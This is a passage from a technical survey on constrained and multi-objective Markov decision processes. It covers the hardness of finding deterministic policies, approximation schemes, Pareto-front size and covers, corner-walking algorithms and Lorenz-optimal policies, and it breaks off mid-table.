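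Suppose the process starts on the left with probability 0.6. A policy that always moves violates the constraint because it earns −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. A policy that always stays satisfies the constraint and earns a main reward of 0.4. Moving with probability 2/3 also satisfies it and earns 0.8. As the probability of starting on the left falls towards 1/2, the main reward of the best randomised policy approaches 1, while that of the only permitted deterministic policy approaches 1/2, the lowest that any policy earns.

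Excluding randomisation also makes the computation harder. With deterministic stationary policies, achievability is NP-complete. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger prove this for discounted rewards, and Delgrange and colleagues prove it for objectives such as the probability of reaching a goal.

Subset Sum asks whether some of the positive integers a₁, …, aₙ add up to z. Delgrange and colleagues translate this problem into an MDP. Let A be the sum of all n integers. The MDP has a start state, one state for each integer, and two goal states that the process never leaves. The only action in the start state leads to state i with probability aᵢ/A. In state i, the policy chooses whether to go to goal 1 or goal 2. The objectives are the probabilities of reaching the two goals, and the target is (z/A, 1 − z/A).

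A deterministic policy selects the subset of numbers whose states it sends to goal 1. If these numbers add up to t, the policy reaches goal 1 with probability t/A and goal 2 with probability 1 − t/A. Meeting the target requires t ≥ z for the first objective and t ≤ z for the second, so the target is achievable exactly when some subset adds up to z. The translation from Subset Sum takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for achievability would also solve Subset Sum, which is NP-complete, in polynomial time.

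For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 14, the process moves at random to one of three states with probabilities 3/14, 5/14 and 6/14. A deterministic policy can achieve the target (8/14, 6/14) by choosing goal 1 in the first two states and goal 2 in the third. No deterministic policy achieves (7/14, 7/14), because the eight such policies reach goal 1 with probabilities of 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14 fourteenths. A randomised policy can achieve it by tossing a fair coin in every state. A policy that randomises only in the second state can also achieve it, by choosing goal 1 never in the first state, with probability 1/5 in the second and always in the third, for a total of 1 + 6 = 7 fourteenths.

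Memory does not help a deterministic policy here, because the policy makes only one choice and each state where it chooses can be reached in only one way. The construction also works with discounted rewards. The choice comes one step after the start, so if choosing goal 1 gives reward (1/γ, 0) and choosing goal 2 gives (0, 1/γ), the expected discounted totals equal the two probabilities.

### Does the hardness come from long numbers?

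Subset Sum is hard only when the numbers are very large. One algorithm goes through the list and records every total that is possible so far. For 3, 5 and 6, the record grows from {0} to {0, 3}, then {0, 3, 5, 8}, then {0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14}. The record never has more than A + 1 entries, so the algorithm is fast when A is in the thousands. But the input is written in binary, and a number with 100 binary digits can be as large as about 10³⁰, so the record can be exponentially larger than the input. Complexity theorists call an NP-hard problem weakly NP-hard if it has an algorithm like this, which is fast when the numbers are small, and strongly NP-hard if it remains NP-hard even with small numbers.

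A reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem proves hardness for deterministic stationary policies without relying on large numbers. A Hamiltonian cycle in a directed graph is a route along the arrows that visits every vertex once and returns to its start, and deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete. Feinberg showed that this problem is a special case of finding an optimal deterministic policy for a constrained discounted MDP.

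*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a version of the Hamiltonian cycle reduction with two bounds. The states are the graph's N vertices, and the actions are the arrows leaving each vertex. Leaving the starting vertex gives reward 1, and every other move gives 0. A deterministic stationary policy that first returns to the start after m steps does so every m steps, so its value is 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ). A policy that never returns has value 1. A deterministic stationary policy therefore follows a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when its value is 1/(1 − γᴺ). The two objectives are the reward and its negative, with targets 1/(1 − γᴺ) and −1/(1 − γᴺ), which together require exactly this value.

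The post sets γ = 1/2, so the possible values get closer together as N grows. With ten vertices, a cycle through all of them has a value of about 1.0010, and a cycle through nine has a value of about 1.0020. The targets need about N binary digits, so the difficulty might still come from the length of the numbers.

A discount factor of 1 − 1/N removes that possibility. With ten vertices, γ is 0.9, a cycle through all ten has a value of about 1.54, a cycle through nine has a value of about 1.63, and shorter cycles have higher values. Only Hamiltonian cycles therefore have a value between 1.2 and 1.6. For larger graphs, the values of a full cycle and a cycle that misses one vertex always differ by more than 1/(3N), so the bounds need only about as many digits as N. Achievability with deterministic stationary policies is therefore strongly NP-hard when the discount factor is part of the input,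 and unless P = NP, no method like the record of totals will solve it in polynomial time for small numbers.

This argument requires a stationary policy. A deterministic policy with memory could go round a smaller loop among the other vertices and still return to the start on the tenth step, so it could earn 1.54 in a graph without a Hamiltonian cycle. The subset-sum argument does apply to deterministic policies with memory.

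### What is left if P is not NP

All of these NP-hardness results rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P and NP are different. PSPACE-hardness is slightly stronger evidence against such algorithms, because a polynomial-time algorithm for many goals would make P equal to PSPACE and therefore also to NP, which PSPACE contains.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis has been refuted, so it can no longer support claims that finding deterministic policies takes exponential time. Besides OpenAI's algorithm, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that also counts the solutions, and its exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables n.

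Such claims could still be true, because a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity. He adds that the best algorithms for Subset Sum still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, and those for the travelling salesman problem, which includes Hamiltonian cycles as a special case, take roughly 2ⁿ. Rewriting either problem as 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no speed-up.

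### Coming close to the target

A deterministic policy that almost meets the target is easier to find. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a fully polynomial approximation scheme for MDPs with a fixed number of steps H and one bound on expected cost. The algorithm returns a deterministic policy, possibly with memory, whose expected cost is no greater than the bound and whose expected reward is within ε of the best such policy's. If no policy satisfies the bound, it reports that.

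McMahan's algorithm swaps the roles of reward and cost by looking for the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a given reward. It adds this required reward, called the demand, to the state. When the policy picks an action, it also assigns a demand to each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of these demands is at least the current demand. The demands serve as the policy's memory. Because each state now includes its own demand, the algorithm can work backwards from the last step, as it could with a single objective.

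Assigning the demands is itself hard. In the example with 3, 5 and 6, let the reward be the probability of reaching goal 1 and the cost be the probability of missing goal 2. A demand of 7/14 at the start requires choosing which of the three next states must reach goal 1. The lowest-cost choice that meets it is 3 + 5 = 8, at a cost of 8/14. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items to reach a required total value at the lowest cost. The algorithm handles the next states one at a time, keeps a table of the value collected so far, and rounds the entries down to keep the table small. Rounding down loosens the demands, so it never raises the policy's cost, but it can lose up to ε of the reward.

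The scheme is consistent with NP-hardness because an approximate answer does not always settle the exact question. With a cost limit of 7/14, the best deterministic policy in the example reaches goal 1 with probability 6/14, so any ε below 1/14 is enough to show that 7/14 cannot be achieved. With 100-digit numbers, the gap between the best probability and the target may be one part in 10¹⁰⁰, which makes a running time polynomial in 1/ε far too long.

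The algorithm's running time is proportional to H⁷S⁵A/ε³ for rewards of bounded size, where H is the number of steps and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states and ten steps, H⁷S⁵ is 10¹⁷, so the theorem mainly shows what is possible in polynomial time. McMahan also assumes either that the size of the rewards is polynomially bounded or, when error is measured as a proportion of the best value, that rewards are never negative. McMahan argues that no such approximation scheme is possible without these conditions, because the problem includes versions of knapsack that do not admit one.

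With two or more bounds, even finding a deterministic policy that respects them all is NP-hard, so an algorithm has to be allowed to break the bounds slightly. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any constant number of bounds. It finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best policy within the bounds and breaks each bound by at most ε. In the example, with both halves of the target (7/14, 7/14) as bounds and ε = 0.1, the algorithm may return the policy worth (8/14, 6/14), which misses the second bound by about 0.07. The running time is exponential in the number of bounds, so it is polynomial only when that number is fixed.

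### Mixed-integer programs in practice

Exact methods for deciding whether a deterministic stationary policy can achieve a value vector usually solve a mixed-integer linear program. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2005) reduces the constrained problem with discounted rewards to such a program, and its method also covers objectives with different discount factors. Delgrange and colleagues wrote and tested programs for undiscounted objectives.

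Their general program describes the policy with 0–1 variables, like the program by Perny and colleagues. Other variables represent the expected total from each state for each objective. The constraints limit each state's total to at most the chosen action's expected immediate reward plus the average total of the next states. For actions not chosen, the program adds constants large enough that the constraints have no effect. The total from the starting state must be at least the target. The number of variables grows with the product of the numbers of states, actions and objectives.

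Without discounting, loops can give the equations more than one solution. Suppose a policy stays in one state for ever and never reaches its goal. The equation for its probability of reaching the goal is x = x, which every number satisfies, so a solver could return a probability of 1. With discounting, the corresponding equation x = γx has only the solution x = 0. Delgrange and colleagues add more 0–1 variables to detect the states where the policy is trapped, and set the totals for those states to 0.

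If the objectives are total rewards, a smaller program can use the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state, as Perny and colleagues' program does in the discounted case. It needs only one extra variable per objective and was faster on almost every test than the general program, which ran out of time on many models.

The tests covered 13 benchmarks in scheduling, planning and network protocols, most of them in two sizes, for a total of 25 models. Each run solved a series of mixed-integer programs to approximate the whole Pareto front of deterministic stationary policies, with a limit of two hours. There were often more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such policies, too many to enumerate. With a tolerance of 1% of each objective's range, 22 of the 25 runs finished, compared with 12 at a tolerance of 0.1%.

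The number of states was a poor predictor of running time. A drone-control model with about 200,000 states and two objectives took 400 seconds at the 1% tolerance, while a job-scheduling model with 117 states and three objectives took 2,042 seconds. Delgrange and colleagues used the solver Gurobi, which works with rounded numbers, and then checked with exact arithmetic that each policy it returned achieved its vector. This check does not guarantee that Gurobi found the best policy, so a computed front may still fall short of the true one.

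The same programs can find deterministic policies with limited memory. Pairing each state with each of K memory settings, and letting the policy choose the next setting along with its action, turns a policy with memory into a stationary one in a larger MDP. Even simple targets can require a lot of memory. Suppose one action leads to goal 1, and another leads to goal 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. A policy that randomly picks one of the two actions at the start and sticks with it can reach the goals with probabilities (1/1,024, 1,023/1,024), but a deterministic policy has to count ten tries of the second action before it switches to the first.

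On one benchmark, which models a server polling its clients, even a little memory gave visibly better trade-offs. Policies that had two memory settings and could switch between them only once did better than policies that recorded which goals they had visited, although that record is all the memory a policy needs if it may randomise.

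## The size of the Pareto front and how to approximate it

Checking one target shows whether that trade-off is available. To see every option, a decision-maker needs the whole Pareto front, and no algorithm can compute the front faster than it can write it down. The running time therefore depends on how many vectors the front contains or, when policies may randomise and the front is a continuous surface, on how many corners it has.

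### Deterministic policies

Perny and colleagues adapt an example that Hansen published in 1979. The process moves through N + 1 states in a row and stays in the last one, where it earns nothing more. In each earlier state, the policy chooses which of two objectives receives the reward. The reward doubles at each step, and there is no discounting.

With N = 3, the rewards are 1, 2 and 4. A policy that gives 1 and 4 to the first objective and 2 to the second earns (5, 2). Every whole number from 0 to 7 has a unique binary representation, so each is the first objective's total under exactly one deterministic policy. In general, the value vectors are (x, 2ᴺ − 1 − x) for x from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1. They all have the same sum, so none dominates another, and all 2ᴺ are Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies. With 21 states, the front has more than a million vectors.

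The rewards in this family grow very large, and the Pareto front sometimes stays much smaller when rewards are small integers. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) bounds the number of vectors when rewards are integers, transitions are deterministic, there is no discounting and the process lasts at most d steps. Each objective's total can then take at most Rd + 1 values, where R bounds the rewards, so q objectives allow at most (Rd + 1)^q vectors. With R = 10, 20 steps and two objectives, that is about 40,000 vectors, although the number of policies may be exponential.

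Each of these conditions matters. With a discount factor of 0.5, the 2ᴺ totals in Hansen's row are all different even if the rewards are only 0 and 1, because a reward of 1 at successive steps counts as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A process that stops with probability 1/2 at each step has the same effect without discounting. If the process can also run forever and the policy can count steps, the front can be infinite, as in the two-state example.

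These results do not cover randomised policies. In Hansen's family, mixing the policy that always favours the first objective with the one that always favours the second produces every point on the segment from (0, 2ᴺ − 1) to (2ᴺ − 1, 0). The exponentially many Pareto-optimal vectors of the deterministic policies all lie on this segment, so with randomisation the Pareto front is the segment itself, which is determined by its two endpoints.

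### Randomised policies

Etessami and colleagues prove that, even for randomised policies, some MDPs with n states and two objectives have a Pareto front with n^Ω(log n) corners, meaning at least n to a power proportional to log n. This lower bound grows faster than any polynomial in n but more slowly than 2ⁿ. When n is 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸.

The proof starts from a shortest-path problem in which every edge of a graph has two costs, such as time and money. In 1983, Carstensen constructed graphs whose trade-off curve between the two costs has this many corners. The nodes lie in layers, and every edge leads from one layer to the next.

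Etessami and colleagues turn such a graph into an MDP with two target states, red and blue. Each node becomes a state, and each edge becomes an action. Let h be the largest cost in the graph and n the number of steps from start to finish. In layer i, counting from 0, choosing an edge with costs c and d has four possible outcomes:

- The process reaches red with probability 2ⁱ(2h − c)/(8h · 2ⁿ).
- It reaches blue with probability 2ⁱ(2h − d)/(8h · 2ⁿ).
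- It continues to the next node with probability 1/2.
- Otherwise, it ends without reaching either target.

The chance of reaching layer i is 1/2ⁱ, whichever path the policy follows. This cancels the factor 2ⁱ, so every edge on the path adds (2h − c)/(8h · 2ⁿ) to the probability of reaching red. Summed over the path, the probability is a constant minus a fixed multiple of the path's total first cost. The same holds for blue and the second cost, so maximising the two probabilities is the same problem as minimising the two costs. Each corner of the MDP's front comes from a deterministic policy, which here is a path, so the front has as many corners as the graph's trade-off curve.

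Shortest paths cannot give a stronger lower bound. *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010) reports that Carstensen also proved a matching upper bound of n^O(log n) for graphs. It also reports Murty's earlier result that the best solution of a general linear program can change exponentially many times as one weight varies. An MDP is a special kind of linear program, so Murty's result alone does not show whether this can happen in MDPs.

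An elementary construction does, because random transitions allow a front to grow faster than paths do. Take two states at each level, F and G. At level 0, F₀ ends the process with (0, 1) and G₀ ends it with (1, 0). In Fₖ, the policy chooses whether to move to Fₖ₋₁ or Gₖ₋₁. In Gₖ it has no choice: it collects a bonus of 1/4ᵏ in both objectives, and a fair coin sends it to Fₖ₋₁ or Gₖ₋₁. The fronts from the first few F states have these corners:

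| Start | Corners of the front |
|---|---|
| F₁ | (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| F₂ | (0, 1), (3/4, 3/4), (1, 0) |
| F₃ | (0, 1), (7/16, 15/16), (3/4, 3/4), (15/16, 7/16), (1, 0) |

To see why the number of edges doubles at each level, let the first objective have weight w and the second 1 − w. Let Dₖ be the best weighted total from Fₖ minus the best weighted total from Gₖ. The larger of two numbers exceeds their average by half the gap between them, so Dₖ = |Dₖ₋₁|/2 − 1/4ᵏ. At level 0, D₀ = 1 − 2w, which crosses zero once as w rises from 0 to 1. At each later level, taking the absolute value turns every zero of Dₖ₋₁ into the bottom of a V, and subtracting the bonus 1/4ᵏ moves that point below zero, so Dₖ has two zeros where Dₖ₋₁ had one.

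Each zero of Dₖ₋₁ is a weight at which the best choice in Fₖ switches, and each switch produces an edge of the front. The front from Fₖ therefore has 2ᵏ⁻¹ edges and 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 corners, although the process has only 2k + 1 states and the bonuses need only about 2k binary digits. With 83 states, the front has more than a trillion corners. Discounting does not shrink the front, because the process visits each level at a known step, so larger rewards can cancel the discount.

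The front can also break into separate pieces if the objectives are not expected totals. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* also considers the probability that a single run's long-run averages meet all the targets. Suppose that, with probability 0.6, a process ends up permanently in a region that gives reward (1, 0) at each step, and otherwise in one that gives (0, 1). The best trade-offs are a target of (1, 0) met with probability 0.6, a target of (0, 1) met with probability 0.4, and a target of (0, 0) met with certainty. The paper proves that only finitely many such probabilities appear on the front, but the upper bound it gives on their number is exponential in the size of the model.

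### Covering the front approximately

Most vectors on a huge front are nearly identical to others on it, so a decision-maker can usually do without most of them. An ε-cover is a set of achievable vectors that contains, for every achievable vector x, some y with (1 + ε)yᵢ ≥ xᵢ in every objective i. With ε = 0.1, (10, 10) covers (11, 9) because 1.1 × 10 = 11.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in 2000 that small covers always exist when the values are positive and bounded. Perny and colleagues explain the proof with a grid whose lines are at powers of 1 + ε, which for ε = 0.1 are 1.1, 1.21, 1.331 and so on. Two numbers between the same pair of adjacent lines differ by a factor of at most 1.1. Any vector in a cell therefore covers all the others in it, so one vector from each nonempty cell is enough to cover them all.

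If values run up to K, each objective has about log K / log(1 + ε) intervals, so with n objectives the grid has about (log K / log(1 + ε))ⁿ cells. A cover needs fewer vectors, because among occupied cells that agree in the first n − 1 objectives, only the one highest in the last objective needs a vector. In Hansen's family with 21 states, values run up to about 2²⁰. Since log 2²⁰ / log 1.1 is about 145.5, 146 vectors cover the 1,048,576 vectors on the front to within 10%.

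Linear programs can find these vectors without listing the front, provided policies may randomise. With two objectives, the algorithm goes through the grid lines of the first objective and, at each line, solves the constrained MDP that maximises the second objective while keeping the first at or above the line. If the solution's first value lies well above the line, the algorithm can skip the lines in between, because the solution already covers the vectors there.

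With more objectives, the algorithm needs one linear program for each combination of grid lines in all the objectives but the last. If values lie between 1 and 10,000, a 10% tolerance takes about 97 programs for two objectives, about 9,400 for three and about 8 × 10¹⁷ for ten. The number grows much more slowly as the tolerance tightens. At 1%, two objectives take about 930 programs and three take about 860,000. For any fixed number of objectives, the method is a fully polynomial approximation scheme, even on the MDPs above whose exact fronts have exponentially many corners.

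Etessami and colleagues obtain the same kind of scheme for the probabilities of satisfying several properties. For long-run averages, Chatterjee and colleagues treat the targets as variables in their linear program and approximate the Pareto front of the resulting program. They can also let the required probabilities vary, so that a user can see how much a higher guaranteed speed lowers the chance of getting it. This raises the number of objectives from n to 3n, and the running time is exponential in that number.

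### The smallest cover

The grid often keeps far more vectors than necessary. In Hansen's example, ten are enough. Each vector's components sum to M = 2²⁰ − 1, and (a, M − a) covers (x, M − x) when x ≤ 1.1a and M − x ≤ 1.1(M − a). The values of x that satisfy both conditions form an interval of length 0.1M, which is one tenth of the line.

For two objectives, a greedy method due to Diakonikolas and Yannakakis finds a cover of the smallest possible size. It starts at the end of the front with the highest first value, (1,048,575, 0) in the example. Among the vectors that cover this point, it picks the one with the highest second value, (953,250, 95,325). It then finds the uncovered vector with the highest first value, (943,717, 104,858), and repeats the process from there. The tenth vector it picks, (95,325, 953,250), covers the rest of the line.

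The greedy cover is as small as possible. Every cover must contain a vector that covers the starting point, and the greedy choice covers that point and reaches at least as far along the front as any alternative. The same argument applies to the part of the front that is still uncovered. Each vector in the cover requires solving two constrained MDPs, one to find the next uncovered point and one to find the best vector that covers it.

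Perny and colleagues compared the two kinds of cover on a 31-state variant of Hansen's family, where deterministic policies have more than half a billion Pareto-optimal vectors.

| Tolerance | Vectors in the grid cover | Vectors in the smallest cover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 361 | 15 |
| 10% | 194 | 8 |
| 15% | 135 | 5 |
| 20% | 104 | 4 |

The greedy method requires the front to be a curve, so that the next uncovered point is well defined. In 2013, Perny and colleagues called it an open problem to find smallest covers for MDPs with three or more objectives.

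For some models, even the smallest cover is exponential in the number of objectives. Suppose the process moves at random to one of five states, and in each state the policy divides one unit of reward between two objectives that appear nowhere else. At a 10% tolerance, one vector covers at most a tenth of the possible divisions in each pair of objectives, as in Hansen's example, and so at most a 100,000th of the combinations across all five pairs. Any cover therefore needs at least 100,000 vectors, although the model has only ten objectives and a handful of states.

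### Covers with deterministic policies

The grid argument does not depend on which policies produced the vectors, so small covers also exist for deterministic policies. Finding them is harder, because even deciding whether a deterministic stationary policy meets one target is NP-complete, and each linear program becomes a mixed-integer program. Perny and colleagues found that current solvers still performed well on reasonably large instances.

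A problem can also be hard when its front is short, as the Hamiltonian-cycle reduction from the previous section shows. In that reduction, leaving the starting vertex of a graph with N vertices gives a reward of 1, other moves give 0, and the discount factor is 1 − 1/N. If we add a second objective that gives 1 whenever the first gives 0, and 0 otherwise, the two discounted totals always add up to N, so every value vector is Pareto-optimal. A deterministic stationary policy's first total depends only on how many steps it takes to return to the start, if it ever does, so the front contains at most N + 1 vectors. Yet deciding whether it contains the vector of a Hamiltonian cycle is NP-complete.

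The difficulty remains for approximation when the tolerance is small. Other policies' first totals differ from a Hamiltonian cycle's by more than 1/(3N). With ε = 1/(3N²), a vector can cover the Hamiltonian cycle's vector only if their first totals differ by at most 1/(3N), so the cover must contain the cycle's own vector. A fully polynomial approximation scheme would compute this cover in time polynomial in N, and could therefore find Hamiltonian cycles. Unless P = NP, no such scheme exists for deterministic stationary policies when the discount factor is part of the input. The argument does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed tolerance such as 10%.

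### Finding every corner with weighted sums

When policies may randomise and the front has few corners, computing the front exactly is feasible. For two objectives, a method dating from the 1970s needs only a solver for ordinary MDPs. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to several independent origins, including Eisner and Severance's work on shared databases.

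The method first finds the two ends of the front. In the two-state example from earlier, starting in state 1, these are ab, with values (3, 1), and ba, with values (0, 6). It then chooses the weights that make the two ends equally good, here 5/8 and 3/8, and solves the weighted MDP. Both ends score 2.25, but the solver returns bb, with values (1, 5), which scores 2.5. This is a new corner, so the method repeats the test on each side of it. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 make ab and bb equally good, and equal weights do the same for bb and ba. No policy scores higher under either pair of weights, so the front has three corners.

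This took five calls to the solver. Nemesch and colleagues report that a front with B corners takes between 2B − 1 and 3B − 2 calls. Calls beyond 2B − 1 occur when the solver returns a policy whose vector lies partway along an edge. The running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of corners.

The survey describes an approximate version by Bazgan and colleagues, which stops splitting a range of weights once the policies at its two ends are good enough for all the weights in between. The number of solver calls is polynomial in the input size and 1/ε, and the method works even if the solver is only approximate. The policies it returns are near-optimal for every weighted sum, but they form a cover in the sense above only if the decision-maker may also mix them. Allowing mixtures can make the list much shorter. In Hansen's family, mixtures of the two extreme policies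 produce the entire front, while a 10% cover without mixing needs ten vectors.

### Walking from corner to corner

With three or more objectives, the front is a surface with many flat faces, and knowing its corners does not immediately show how they fit together. Two recent papers give methods that find the complete surface by moving along its edges. Both rely on the fact that neighbouring corners usually come from deterministic policies that differ in only one state. In the two-state example, the corners from left to right are ba, bb and ab, and each step changes one letter.

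This follows from the polytope of occupancy measures. Moving along one of its edges shifts weight from one action to another in one state and keeps the other choices fixed. The edges of the front are images of these edges, unless the images of several edges happen to line up.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* uses this for discounted rewards. Its algorithm solves one weighted-sum problem with positive weights to find a first corner, then puts that corner in a queue. For each corner in the queue, it does the following:

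1. It evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from the current one in a single state, and discards those that others dominate.
2. It computes the faces that meet at the current corner in the convex hull of the remaining vectors.
3. It keeps the faces on which some strictly positive weights are constant and maximal, and adds their other corners to the queue.

In the two-state example, the neighbours of ab are bb, with value (1, 5), and aa, with value (2, 2). The edge to bb maximises a weighted sum with weights 2 and 1, so it belongs to the front. The edge to aa lies on the lower-left side of the triangle that the three vectors form, and it maximises no weighted sum with positive weights. The algorithm therefore moves on to bb and never explores aa further. It always finds the whole front, because each corner of the front has an edge to another corner, unless there is only one.

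The third step is necessary because the policies at two Pareto-optimal corners can differ in only one state without an edge of the front joining them. Luo and Pappas, who treat long-run average costs, state that the edge between two such policies always lies on the front, but this is not true in general. For example, suppose a process has one state and three actions, which cost (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0) per step. Each action gives a Pareto-optimal policy, and any two of these policies differ in one state. But choosing the first and last actions with equal probability costs (2, 2) per step on average, which is worse in both objectives than (1, 1).

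### When the walk works

The discounted version requires that every state could be the starting state. Otherwise, a policy's action in a state it never visits has no effect, and the walk can get stuck. Suppose the policy goes left at the start and earns (1, 0), but would take a useless action if it went right. Going right and then taking the good action earns (0, 1). Changing only the first move earns (0, 0), and changing only the unused action still earns (1, 0). The policies at the two corners differ in two states, so no single change leads from one to the other.

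Even when every state is a possible start, the one-state property holds only almost surely. Exceptions have probability zero if the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn from a continuous distribution, but handwritten models often contain round numbers and ties. Hansen's family is an exception because the two ends of its front differ in all N choices. Small random changes to its rewards remove the ties. The front then has N + 1 corners, and moving along it from one end to the other changes the N choices one at a time.

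For long-run average costs, Luo and Pappas assume that under every stationary policy the process has the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts. The crossing process described earlier, in which a policy can stay in A for ever or move to B for ever, violates this assumption.

They also give a formula for reaching a point on an edge. Suppose two policies differ in one state, and the first spends half of its time there and the second a quarter. To get an equal mixture of their long-run costs, a policy should choose the first policy's action with probability 2/3 at each visit to that state, because the first policy spends twice as much time there as the second.

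Some problems have structure that makes the walk very short. Luo and Pappas study a sensor that sends updates over an unreliable channel and must balance estimation error against how often it transmits. The best policies for weighted sums all transmit once the number of steps since the last successful update reaches a threshold. Each corner has as many neighbours as there are possible waiting times, but only the two with adjacent thresholds need checking, so the walk can trace the front without solving any MDPs. When 30% of transmissions succeed, one of these policies is optimal for every cost per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1, so every weight tried in that range would return the same policy.

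### What the walk costs

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* compares running times on small models with five or eight states. One benchmark evaluates every deterministic policy, discards the dominated ones and computes the convex hull. With eight states and seven actions, there are about 5.8 million deterministic policies, but each corner has only 48 neighbours. As the number of actions grew from five to seven, the benchmark's running time rose steeply, while the walk's running time stayed manageable.

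The paper also compared the walk with Optimistic Linear Support, a method that repeatedly chooses new weights and solves the resulting MDP, on problems with four objectives. The walk was faster once the models were slightly larger. It solves only one MDP and avoids a bookkeeping step whose computation grows with the square of the number of corners.

This advantage may not carry over to large models with few corners. With 100,000 states and ten actions, each corner has 900,000 neighbours. Evaluating them all separately could take much longer than solving the one or two weighted-sum problems that the older methods need per corner.

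Changing one state's action at a time is much less effective for finding every Pareto-optimal deterministic policy, including the unsupported ones. Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, study this search with a policy's worst, average and best performance under uncertain transition probabilities as the objectives. They prove that, from any starting policy, a chain of one-state changes leads to any given Pareto-optimal policy in at most as many steps as there are states, and that no policy on the chain is dominated by the one before it.

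Unsupported vectors do not lie on the outer surface, however, so the search cannot use its faces to decide which changes are worth following. It may have to keep huge numbers of policies that turn out to be dominated. In the worst case, it examines every policy, even if the final front is tiny. Scheftelowitsch and colleagues expect this to require too much computation and propose a heuristic instead.

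The walk wastes much less computation for randomised policies, but its running time still grows in proportion to the number of corners. For the family of F and G states above, a program that listed a million corners per second would take about 13 days with 83 states and more than 36,000 years with 123. With two objectives and a 10% tolerance, the grid method would solve at most a few hundred linear programs for either model.

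## Lorenz-optimal policies

Pareto dominance ignores how evenly a policy distributes rewards. If two objectives represent two people, a policy that gives everything to one person and a policy that treats both equally can both be Pareto-optimal. Lorenz dominance, which economists use to compare income distributions and which Perny and colleagues brought to MDPs, removes some uneven policies without requiring weights or targets from the decision-maker. It can reduce a Pareto front of a million vectors to two, but it can also leave exponentially many. Finding even one Lorenz-optimal deterministic policy is NP-hard.

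### Transfers and Lorenz vectors

Lorenz optimality is based on the transfer principle, which economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle. Under this principle, if objective i gets more than objective j in a value vector, moving some reward from i to j gives a better vector, as long as the amount moved is less than the gap between them. For example, the gap in (14, 6) is 8. Moving 4 gives (10, 10), and moving 7 gives (7, 13), which is still slightly more even than (14, 6). Moving 8 only swaps the two values, and moving more than 8 widens the gap.

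On its own, the principle compares only vectors with the same total, but combined with Pareto dominance it can also compare some vectors with different totals. For example, neither (11, 11) nor (12, 9) Pareto-dominates the other. But moving 1 from the first objective to the second turns (12, 9) into (11, 10), which (11, 11) Pareto-dominates. Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore prefer (11, 11) to (12, 9).

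Lorenz vectors make such comparisons mechanical. To compute the Lorenz vector L(v), sort the components of v from smallest to largest, v₍₁₎ ≤ v₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍ₙ₎, and take running sums:

L(v) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎ + … + v₍ₙ₎).

The first entry of the Lorenz vector L(v) is the smallest component of v, and the last is the sum of all components. For example, L(6, 1, 4) = (1, 5, 11). One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. For example, (11, 11) Lorenz-dominates (12, 9) because L(11, 11) = (11, 22) and L(12, 9) = (9, 21).

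A theorem that Perny and colleagues take from a 1976 paper by Chong shows that the two routes agree. Every Pareto improvement or transfer produces a vector that Lorenz-dominates the original. Conversely, if v Lorenz-dominates v′, some sequence of transfers and Pareto improvements turns v′ into v, up to the order of the components, which does not affect the Lorenz vector.

With two objectives, the converse has a short proof. Suppose (c, d) Lorenz-dominates (a, b), with the smaller component written first in each. Then c ≥ a and c + d ≥ a + b. If c is at most (a + b)/2, moving c − a from the larger component of (a, b) to the smaller gives (c, a + b − c), and raising the second component to d gives (c, d). If c is more than (a + b)/2, equalising the two components of (a, b) and then raising both gives (c, d).

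Lorenz dominance is therefore the smallest transitive relation that satisfies both principles. Every Lorenz-optimal vector is also Pareto-optimal, because any Pareto improvement is a Lorenz improvement.

This caution means that very uneven vectors can remain Lorenz-optimal. A vector with the highest achievable total is Lorenz-dominated only if a more even vector has the same total. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, give the example of (8, 0) and (3, 4). Their Lorenz vectors are (0, 8) and (3, 7), so neither dominates, although few people would call (8, 0) fair.

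Michailidis and colleagues also define a weaker version of Lorenz dominance for decision-makers who want to keep more options. They sort each vector's components in increasing order, then add to each component 1 − λ times the sum of those before it, where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives the Lorenz vector, and λ = 1 gives the sorted vector. The vector (11, 11) becomes (11, 11 + 11(1 − λ)) and (12, 9) becomes (9, 12 + 9(1 − λ)), so (11, 11) dominates only when λ is at most 1/2. They prove that the set of undominated vectors never shrinks as λ rises, and that it always contains the Lorenz-optimal vectors and lies within the Pareto front.

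### The two-state example

From state 1, the four deterministic stationary policies have these Lorenz vectors.

| Policy | Value vector | Lorenz vector |
|---|---|---|
| aa | (2, 2) | (2, 4) |
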